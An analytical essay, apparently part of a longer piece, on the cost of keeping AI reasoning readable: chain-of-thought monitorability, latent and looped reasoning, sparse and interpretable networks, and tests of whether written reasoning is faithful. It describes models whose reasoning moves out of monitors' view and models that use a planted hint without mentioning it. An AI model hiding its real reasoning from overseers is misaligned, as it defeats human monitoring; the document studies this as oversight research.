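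Token counts can also be a misleading measure of the tax. In an article reproduced in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance. If a Luna token takes less than 56% of the compute of a Sol token, Luna still uses less compute overall. If its longer reasoning were also easier to monitor, a developer who chose Luna would get more readable reasoning while saving compute.

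The tax doesn't include the compute used by the monitor. OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when they were larger or reasoned for longer, and that longer reasoning helped them more when they could read the chain of thought. Good monitoring may therefore require a second model that uses a lot of compute. One way to limit this compute is to ask the first model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint, only when something needs a closer look. Follow-up questions helped most when the model had originally reasoned at low effort. The reasoning behind the follow-up answer was more useful to the monitor than the answer itself.

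### A newer model that writes less

The reassuring findings from 2025 hold less well for the next generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company's new flagship model has a less monitorable chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has also described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though the company still considers the model's reasoning legible and informative.

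The size of Astra's decline depends on whether the comparison accounts for the length of the chains of thought. When both models ran at medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower on almost every task, but its chains were also much shorter, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap narrowed, and on several tasks it largely closed for the longer chains.

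The gap remained on some tasks. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to that opinion. A monitor could not have detected the influence by reading more text of the same kind.

A developer who plans to run Astra at medium effort needs the first comparison, because the monitor will have to use those short chains. Someone who wants to know whether Astra's text has become less informative should compare chains of equal length. Neither comparison controls for capability. If Astra can solve a problem in 500 tokens that takes Sol 3,000, a 500-token chain may be a complete solution from Astra and only the beginning of one from Sol. In the study of the monitorability tax, researchers avoided this problem by comparing models at equal capability.

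Astra can also solve much longer problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave it competition mathematics problems to solve in a single forward pass, or one run through the network's layers. Its 50% time horizon, the length of problem it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes, but notes that existing test problems are too short to measure it well.

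Requiring readable reasoning adds little compute when a model needs to write its steps to get the right answer, but when it can answer correctly at once, every token of explanation is extra. Suppose a model could answer in 10 tokens and the developer requires 500 tokens of reasoning first. Writing the output then takes 51 times as much compute, ignoring the compute used to read the question.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. They find that some architectural changes have the same effect. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though they call their measures imperfect proxies. If they are right, the monitorability tax will probably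 rise too, since a developer will have to either forgo a more capable model or make it write much more than it needs to.

Training might push in the other direction. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes a method that lets a network stop partway through its layers when it has done enough to predict the next token, then trains it to stop earlier, so that it has to move longer calculations into text. Preliminary results show only a minimal loss of capability. The longer text would increase the compute for each question, but stopping early would reduce the compute for each token, so total compute could rise or fall.

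### What text adds and what it limits

A network of modest depth can carry out very long calculations by using its text as working memory. In a network with 20 layers, a calculation can pass through at most 20 layers before the network produces a token. If the network writes 1,000 tokens, and each depends on the one before, the calculation can pass through up to 20,000 layers in sequence.

The drawback is that each token carries little information. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one conveys at most about 17 bits. The internal state that produced it might consist of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is nearly 4,000 times as much.

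That ratio exaggerates the loss. The network can't use every bit, and it can still look up internal states from earlier positions when it processes later tokens. Only results from late layers have to pass through the text. For example, if a late layer finds two promising ways to continue a proof, the next token might reflect only one. Latent reasoning is meant to remove this restriction.

### Feeding the internal state back

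The best-known early method is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An ordinary model turns its final internal state into a token and then reads that token back. Coconut skips the token and uses the internal state itself as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the process in a form close to this:

h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t),  e_(t+1) = g(h_t).

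Here x is the question, F is the network and h_t is its internal state after t steps. The function g prepares that state as the next input and may leave it unchanged. After a set number of steps, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer.

Because the model doesn't have to choose a word, its internal state can in principle represent several possible next steps at once. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) relates this to breadth-first search, in which a program explores several branches of a problem before committing to one.

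Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On grade-school mathematics, Coconut answered 34.1% of questions correctly, using about 8 tokens or latent steps per question. The same model trained to write its reasoning answered 42.9% correctly, using 25 tokens. On a logic task that required planning ahead, much like a search, Coconut answered 97.0% correctly, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning, and again used fewer steps.

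Coconut and a related method, CODI, avoid the computation of writing out reasoning at run time, but training them still takes the work of obtaining readable solutions. Coconut starts with worked solutions and gradually replaces parts of them with latent steps. CODI learns to compress written explanations into internal states.

Models that reason in latent steps are also awkward to train. When a worked solution is written out, the network can process all its tokens at once. A latent step can't be computed until the one before it has been, so training has to go through the steps in order. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes an approach that refines all the latent steps together, but it too trains on written solutions.

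The internal states may account for only part of the benefit. *The Weight of Silence* argues from chess experiments that the model's weights matter more than its latent scratchpad. A developer could check this for another model by keeping the trained weights and disrupting the latent steps. If accuracy barely changed, the model would not need those steps, and comparing them with a written chain of thought would provide little evidence about the merits of latent reasoning.

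### Running the same layers several times

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, lengthen each token's computation by running some of their layers several times. In a common design, a few layers at the start and end run once, and a block in the middle repeats.

Suppose a network has 20 layers and runs the middle 16 four times. Each token then passes through 68 layers, which takes 3.4 times as much compute as running each layer once. This increases the model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest calculation it can carry out without writing anything. But a 1,000-token chain of thought in the original network passes through 20,000 layers. To match that in a single token, the network would have to run the middle block about 1,250 times.

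Looping makes training less stable. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) tests looping on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Without measures to stabilise training, a six-layer model with about 100 million parameters had a perplexity of 26.26 (lower is better). Running the layers three times raised this to 27.61, despite the extra compute. With six loops, training broke down and perplexity reached 1,311. A developer therefore can't simply add loops to an ordinary training setup, but the paper proposes ways to stabilise the training.

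Other recent results are better. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies looping to models that produce text by filling in hidden words over several rounds. On grade-school mathematics, looping raised accuracy by up to 8.5 percentage points over a model of the same size, and the looped model reached the ordinary model's final accuracy with 43% of the training compute. It also beat a deeper, 21-layer model by 2.7 points when run for eight loops and by 3.4 points when run for sixteen.

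The comparison gives the looped model and the deeper, 21-layer model about the same compute per training step, but the looped model uses more compute at run time. It has 14 layers and repeats two of them, so it applies 28 layers in each round of writing with eight loops and 44 with sixteen. Some of its advantage over the 21-layer model may therefore come from this extra compute.

*Parcae* (2026) compares looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters and the same training budget. It finds that the best use of a larger budget is to increase the number of loops and the amount of training data together. Adding loops at run time helps less and less, so a developer can't count on replacing a long chain of thought by repeating the layers hundreds of times.

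*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* shrinks the repeated block as the number of loops grows, to separate the effect of looping from that of extra compute. Instead of 16 middle layers that run once, a model might have 8 that run twice, 4 that run four times or 2 that run eight times. The compute per token stays about the same, but the looped models have about 61%, 41% and 31% of the unlooped model's parameters. This design tests whether repeating layers is better than having more of them, but a developer interested in legibility also needs to know how repeating layers compares with having the model write more text.

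*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. It finds that a programming model does best with one extra loop, and that written reasoning and looping together improve results by more than the sum of their separate gains. It suggests that the written steps divide up the problem, while looping improves the computation behind each step. If this holds for larger models, looping would make written reasoning more useful, at least on hard problems.

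### When a saving in tokens is not a saving

A Coconut-style latent step takes a full pass through the network, so it takes about as much compute as writing a token. With looping, each token takes more compute. The number of tokens saved, which studies of latent reasoning often highlight, can therefore overstate the compute saved.

Suppose an ordinary model with 20 layers writes 1,000 tokens per question and gets 82% of its answers right, while a looped model that applies 68 layers per token writes 300 tokens and gets 80% right. The ordinary model applies 20,000 layers per question and the looped model 20,400, so the looped model is less accurate and saves no compute. Counting only tokens would wrongly suggest that it cuts compute by 70% for a loss of two percentage points.

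Unequal training compute can distort the result in the same way. If both models train on the same amount of text, the looped model uses 3.4 times as much compute. A fairer test would train the ordinary model with the same compute as the looped one, using more data or more parameters.

The error can also favour written reasoning. A developer might test a latent model limited to six internal steps against a model that writes a 1,000-token chain of thought, and conclude that latent reasoning doesn't work. Both models should be able to use the same total compute, and the developer should try several ways of dividing it between internal steps and text. Plotting accuracy against compute for each model would then show how much more compute the readable one needs to reach a given accuracy.

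### Whether hidden reasoning has overtaken written reasoning

As of December 2026, no public evidence shows latent reasoning outperforming written reasoning at scale. Davies and Bearman reviewed developers' disclosures through October and found no confirmation that any frontier model uses a latent-reasoning architecture. Coconut and the looped models have succeeded mostly with small networks or on narrow tasks, and few of the experiments compare latent and written reasoning at equal compute.

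Astra is the most disputed case. Just before its release, the news site The Information reported that it used recurrent depth. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes fears that this was a step towards opaque reasoning. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

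Pachocki also said that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, according to 华尔街见闻. If so, any looping in Astra adds far less depth than a long chain of thought does. This would fit the finding in *LoopCoder-v2* that one extra loop worked best.

Raschka doubts that looping made Astra's reasoning shorter, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less whatever its architecture. This is plausible, and it would also explain why Sol writes less than Luna. But Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so both explanations could be partly right. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes without knowing Astra's design.

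Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to give qualified outsiders access to the chain of thought and relevant architectural details. They also argue that competition may make each developer reluctant to accept the drawbacks of monitorability unless its rivals do too. OpenAI released Astra even though its own tests had shown the decline.

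## Estimating the cost of sparse circuits and other readable network internals

A developer who can't rely on a model's written reasoning could try to read the network's internal computation instead. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic sees this as increasingly urgent because its newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The developer could train a network that is easier to read, translate a trained network into a readable form, or show that ordinary networks are already readable enough.

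### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one behaviour even when the rest of the network is switched off. In a dense network, where nearly every weight is nonzero, the circuit may be huge because the network can spread one concept over thousands of units. If training leaves each unit with only a few connections, the network is less able to spread concepts this way, and a person can trace a unit's inputs by hand.

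Gao and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained their sparse transformers on Python code. One of their tests was whether a network closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They traced the whole circuit for this:

1. An early layer reads the opening mark and computes two numbers. The first is positive for either kind of mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
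2. A later attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, finds the place where the first number is high and copies the second number from there to the current position.
3. If the copied number is positive, the network predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the network predicts a single one.

This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is one unit or channel, and an edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges in total, so someone examining them without knowing the task would have to rule out 32 irrelevant edges.

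Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A long list dilutes the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense networks of similar ability. But this circuit is harder to isolate, because its main components have 283 edges and some minor parts left out of this description have 1,217 more.

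### How much smaller the circuits are

To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the network must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. It learns which nodes it can remove and freezes them at their average values. Loss measures how badly a network predicts, and a loss of 0.15 means that the circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%. The final score is the geometric mean of the circuits' edge counts across the tasks.

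When a sparse and a dense network predicted ordinary Python code equally well, the sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. But freezing nodes at their average is a fairly lenient test. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other text, and Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't fully pass it.

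Longer training improved the networks' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. It is therefore no substitute for the wider networks described earlier, which had both better predictions and smaller circuits.

A small circuit for one task doesn't show what its weights do outside that task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights on general text. They removed a weight, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing where those changes occurred. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For the rule to count as good, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight only where the rule didn't apply could undo at most 25%. The rule also had to keep working on new text.

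By their strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had such a rule for when they matter, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on different data. A fairer comparison uses two models with the same architecture and training text, where the rates were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. About 98% of the sparse model's weights were zero. If these rates held throughout both networks, about 98,500 of every 100,000 weights in the dense model would lack a rule. The sparse model would have only 2,000 nonzero weights per 100,000, and about 1,800 of those would lack one. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer weights to explain.

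Larger sparse networks exist, but they are less sparse. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, with up to 90% of the weights at zero. At least one weight in ten is therefore nonzero, compared with one in a thousand in OpenAI's sparsest models. Such networks are easier to train, but the share of connections a person has to trace is at least a hundred times as large.

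### Where the extra compute goes

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense network takes ten days to train, a comparable sparse network would take about 3 to 27 years on the same machines. The source of the extra compute determines how much of it a developer could ever avoid.

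Sparse networks need extra width partly to make up for lost expressive power. A network of fixed size can compute fewer functions when most of its weights must be zero, so it predicts worse. Widening it helps because the remaining weights have more possible positions, and those positions carry information in addition to the weights' values. For example, specifying which million of a billion possible connections to keep takes about 11 million bits.

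The wider network takes a lot of compute because ordinary hardware multiplies by the zeros too. Suppose a sparse network with a billion possible connections and a million nonzero weights predicts as well as a dense network with two million weights. The sparse network then needs 500 times as many multiplications, although only one in a thousand of them affects the result. If a computer could skip the zeros without any overhead, the sparse network would need half as many multiplications as the dense one.

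Current chips can't do this. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on the circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits, which can skip zeros. Skipping zeros should therefore be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. With one nonzero weight in a thousand, it could be at most about 60 times faster on this chip. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only when fewer than 1% were nonzero, because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time. They argue that even purpose-built chips could never make sparse networks as efficient as dense ones, since routing individual weights takes up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic.

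Training is also hard to speed up because it has to search for which connections to use. Each training step involves three multiplications of similar size for every weight matrix. Two of them use the weights themselves, so a program could skip the zeros. The third calculates how each weight should change, including the weights that are currently zero, to find which missing connections would be worth adding. Even if the first two took no time, the step would be at most three times as fast. Gao and colleagues think a program could estimate the third multiplication or do it less often, but they haven't shown this.

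Gao and colleagues report other signs that good connections are hard to find. Many units stop responding to any input during training. Results are better when the network starts dense and loses its connections gradually, often over half of the training run, which requires the compute of a dense network for much of the search. They also doubt that their method searches the possible sets of connections efficiently.

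A developer could measure the search for connections separately by training the sparse network twice. The first run would find a set of connections in the usual way. The second would start from fresh weights and use only those connections. If the second run quickly reached the same loss, most of the difficulty would lie in choosing the connections. If it didn't, adjusting the weights of a sparse network would itself be hard. Counting only multiplications by nonzero weights in both runs would remove the effect of the hardware.

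### Building readable units into the network

Sparsity limits how many connections a network has, but a developer can also restrict what its units compute. Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, has trained transformers in which many of the internal values must lie between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means a feature is present, and a value near 0 means it is absent.

In the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, Oskin's units combine two such values, A and B. One kind of unit computes A × B, meaning "A and B", and the other A × (1 − B), meaning "A but not B". If A detects superlatives at 0.9 and B detects negative words at 0.8, the first unit gives 0.72 and the second gives 0.18. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, extends the idea to attention heads and traces one prediction through the resulting model. After "it was the best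 of times, it was the", the model predicts "worst", partly because of a unit that combines a superlative detector with a negation detector.

These networks have the same number of parameters as ordinary ones. At 125 million parameters, Oskin found that they matched a conventional network on three standard tests of language and reasoning. The only clear loss was in a design where every attention head had bounded values, which had higher perplexity on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The gap shrank when Oskin changed the training penalties. But Oskin trained each design only once, so the comparison could miss a small difference. Some mixtures of bounded and ordinary heads failed to train.

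Oskin first tried to make each attention head's output readable by tying it to the model's vocabulary. The heads learned to produce the same output regardless of the text, because favouring common words was an easy way to reduce the loss. Restricting what a head detects, while leaving its output unrestricted, produced much more useful detectors.

A similar failure occurred with a penalty meant to make detectors decisive. For a value v between 0 and 1, the penalty is the average of v(1 − v), which is zero only if v is always 0 or 1. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, rewrites it as

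average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the average of v. A detector that is 1 in a tenth of contexts and 0 in the rest has μ = 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, so its penalty is zero. A unit stuck at 0 also has a penalty of zero, and gradient descent finds it more easily. Oskin fixed this by adding a second penalty on units whose variance is too low. In the resulting model, 78% of the feed-forward inputs (the A and B values) and 50% of the attention values were decisive and varied with context, again with no visible loss of quality.

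These percentages don't measure whether a person can understand the units. A unit can switch cleanly between 0 and 1 and still respond to an odd mixture of things, and only about half of the feed-forward detectors had an output that matched a recognisable category of words. So a modest requirement may partly explain why the model lost so little quality. Oskin made the model easier to read by discouraging units from switching on together, which reduced the number of units for one concept from 562 to one without lowering quality on the tests. A loss might appear when the model has to combine familiar concepts in new ways, which Oskin didn't measure.

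### Translating a finished network

Sparse autoencoders leave the original training alone. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, describes how they explain a network's activations, the numbers its units pass on, using a few features from a very large pool. If x is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F.

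Each d is a fixed direction that ideally corresponds to one concept, each f is the strength of that concept in the current text, and b is a constant. Training penalises nonzero strengths, so nearly all are zero at any one time. Anthropic (2025) used tools of this kind first to identify features and then to describe the circuits through which they interact.

An autoencoder's approximation of a network's activations leaves out some information. Researchers measure how much this matters by replacing the original activations with the approximation and running the rest of the network. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Explaining a whole circuit means replacing activations at several layers, which could make the predictions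 even worse.

Researchers had often reported figures that made autoencoders look much better. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 when one layer is switched off and to 2.2 when an autoencoder replaces that layer. The autoencoder "recovers" 97.5% of the loss. But a good model improves very slowly with more training, so a difference of 0.2 may represent most of the compute used to train it. Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's sparse training work, agreed that compute was the better measure. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda also found Bushnaq's claim plausible but warned that converting loss to compute is difficult. The estimate covers the best autoencoders of 2024, and later ones may lose less.

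A developer loses this performance only if the translation replaces the model. If the original keeps running and the translation only explains it, performance is unaffected, but the part of the computation that the translation leaves unexplained could contain what the reader is looking for. A small tree that explains a model without replacing it has the same weakness.

Gao and colleagues tried to combine translation with sparse training. They trained a sparse network alongside a finished dense one, with "bridges" that convert the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the dense network became much more likely to predict the other mark. A test on another task had a weaker effect. Since doing this for a whole frontier model would take too much compute, they suggest training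 the sparse network only on important behaviour such as deception.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity that overlaps with others. If this explanation is wrong, or applies only to parts of a network, requiring readable internals might add very little to the cost of training.

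Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an older image network whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable, with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The improvements were meant to help deep layers learn, so in this case better training made the network more readable without a tradeoff.

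For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because they can have different meanings. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. One neuron, for example, responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Whether that counts as one job is a matter of judgement, and Cammarata says the percentage depends on where the auditor draws the line and how many weak activations the audit includes. Cammarata calls the conclusion a working hypothesis.

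Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic tests from the same company. They studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, which another model used to tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text is unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the model predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. Using those predictions in place of the neuron repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing it, measured against the most that such a test could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

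In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

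A neuron could pass the test and still serve many unrelated purposes at different times, so a reader would need to know the context to understand it. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually keeps a fact unless they alter many neurons. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person could read each one but would have to read many of them.

The number of parts is the strongest reason to doubt that a network can be readable without some sacrifice. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated Goodfire's removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to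 about 286,000. At one second per neuron, reading the computation behind a single token in the largest model would take about 79 hours. Bushnaq's warning also applies, because a 2.9% rise in loss could be equivalent to losing a considerable amount of training compute.

Readable neurons don't make the rest of the network readable. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects little superposition in the neurons but something like it in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. This may help explain why Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could interpret so few individual weights in dense networks. A neuron can have a clear overall purpose even if its thousands of connections make little sense one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's dense models were also very small, so the weights of newer and larger ones might be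 easier to interpret.

Even with these limits, the findings weaken the case for translation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. Using the neurons directly avoids both training the autoencoder and the errors it introduces.

### A large multiple or an intractable search

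Weight-sparse training is the closest of these methods to proper learning. The learner must output a network with a limited number of nonzero weights, and choosing those weights resembles the NP-hard search for the shortest OR of conditions. But much of the compute overhead measured so far probably comes from multiplying by zeros, which increases the compute for each step by a large but predictable factor. The overhead doesn't look like the result of a hard search such as the three-checklist problem, whose difficulty grows extremely fast with the number of facts.

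We don't know whether the factor would stay the same for more capable networks. Gao and colleagues give a range for it but no trend, and sparse networks have so far become hard to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The search may be harder at that size, or there may be no simple mechanisms to find. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no short description can capture. If so, the readable form would not be expressive enough, and better search methods wouldn't help.

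Oskin's networks suggest a way to keep the search easy. Their values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so training can adjust them gradually. Problems began when the penalty pushed the values hard towards 0 or 1. Similarly, a scorecard with unrestricted weights is easier to learn than one whose weights must be 0 or 1, but this is only an analogy, because the scorecard theorem is about weights and Oskin's penalty acts on activations.

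If Cammarata is right, ordinary training already produces networks in the permitted class, at least for readers who accept descriptions of single neurons. This would be a stronger version of the argument from many good models, because the developer wouldn't have to steer training towards readable ones. The developer would still have to interpret the network, but can limit that work by asking a narrow question. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this by choosing neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For changing a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. A developer can run tests like these on an existing model before deciding whether to pay for a sparse one.

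## Checking that the readable text is the reasoning that was used

A developer can spend extra resources on readable chain of thought, both in training and on every question, and still get text that has little to do with how the model reaches its answers. A proper learner can't fail this way. If it outputs three checklists, those checklists determine the decisions, so anyone who understands them can predict what will happen to the next applicant. But a language model might write three clear paragraphs about an applicant's income after its network has computed a refusal based on the postcode.

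The reasoning can bypass the text in two ways. The network may work out the answer while it processes the question and then write a justification. Or it may work out the answer as it writes, but in internal numbers that the words don't describe. Nobody can yet compare a text with the network's whole computation, so researchers look for signs of these failures by changing the question or the text, or by giving the text to another reader.

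### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask again, adding a note that a professor favours C, and the model switches to C. The note probably caused the switch, so a faithful account of the model's reasoning would mention the note.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test on reasoning models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. Training can change these rates, as the CoT Gradient experiment showed.

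The calculation has to allow for chance, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 200 times when given the hint, and 40 times when asked again without it. The hint then caused about 160 of the 200 switches. If 50 chains of thought mention the hint, the rate of mention is 25% when calculated from all the switches, but about 31% when calculated from those the hint caused.

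Following a hint takes very little computation, since the network only has to find the letter C and copy it. A model that doesn't mention the hint may still be unable to plan an elaborate fraud without writing anything down. The test is therefore better evidence about small influences on an answer, such as flattery or a patient's stated opinion, than about long reasoning.

### Cutting and editing the text

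Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by altering the text. In a truncation test, they stop the chain of thought partway and make the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer with none of the text as with all of it, it probably didn't need the text.

In an editing test, researchers insert a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let the model continue. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and add 15, and it writes 408 for the product. The researchers change 408 to 418. An answer of 433 shows that the model took the product from the text. An answer of 423 is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the text, or it may have detected the mistake and corrected it without writing the correction.

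Lanham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, ran both tests in 2023 and found that models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Those models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Korbak and colleagues advise limited trust in such text because it is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model writes.

A model can also need the text without using its meaning, because every extra token, even a dot, gives the network another pass of computation. Researchers can check for this by replacing the reasoning with the same number of dots. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model needed only the extra computation. Researchers can also reword each sentence without changing its meaning. If accuracy then falls, the original wording may have carried information that a reader would miss.

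### Looking for missing steps

Researchers can also score the text's coverage, meaning how many of the necessary steps it contains, without changing the text. To check that their AI judge could detect problems, Emmons and colleagues damaged good chains of thought. They encoded some, translated others into an invented language, and deleted paragraphs or important steps from the rest. Encoding or translating the text cut legibility scores to between 0% and 50%. Deleting steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high, so the judge could distinguish missing steps from unreadable text.

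Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and the model with the highest coverage, so it might have favoured its own style, but a second judge gave similar scores. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's chains lost marks because the final solution was "never mentioned or supported by the reasoning".

A network that solved a problem internally and then wrote a textbook derivation would get full marks. Emmons and colleagues therefore score only problems they consider too hard to solve without written steps. If that assumption holds, the model must have done the necessary reasoning in the text, and a high coverage score means a person can find it there. If a newer model can solve the same problems without writing, the score loses most of its value as evidence of faithfulness, even if it stays at 99%.

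### Asking a weaker model to finish the work

An AI judge may fill in gaps in the reasoning without noticing, because it can often solve the problem itself. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* avoids this by giving the reasoning to much weaker models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. It uses 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions.

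A weaker model reads the opening of a chain, continues the reasoning and gives an answer. The test repeats this with longer and longer openings, and averages the weaker model's accuracy over all of them. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time after reading a quarter of each chain in a set, 40% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after the whole chain. The average is 55%. If another set leaves out the useful steps and reveals the answer only at the end, the figures might be 10%, 10%, 10% and 90%, for an average of 30%.

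GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models on the original questions, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for usefulness to the weaker models. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate apart from a smaller GPT-OSS model, ranked first and third. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39, which is fairly weak. The paper's conclusion that the best performers rank lowest is therefore too strong.

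Brevity explains part of the pattern. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and came seventh, while OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 and came second. Training a model to reason concisely may therefore save compute but make its reasoning less useful to weaker models. However, the correlation with accuracy barely changed after the researchers adjusted for length, so length isn't the whole explanation. The ranking also stayed similar when they left out every opening that already contained the answer, so the weaker models didn't succeed just by copying it.

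Success on this test shows that the text contains steps that help another model reach the answer, but not that the stronger model used them. Checking that takes an editing test, in which someone alters the steps and sees whether the stronger model's answer changes. A developer could run both tests on the same chains. If the steps help another model and altering them changes the stronger model's answer, the stronger model probably used them.

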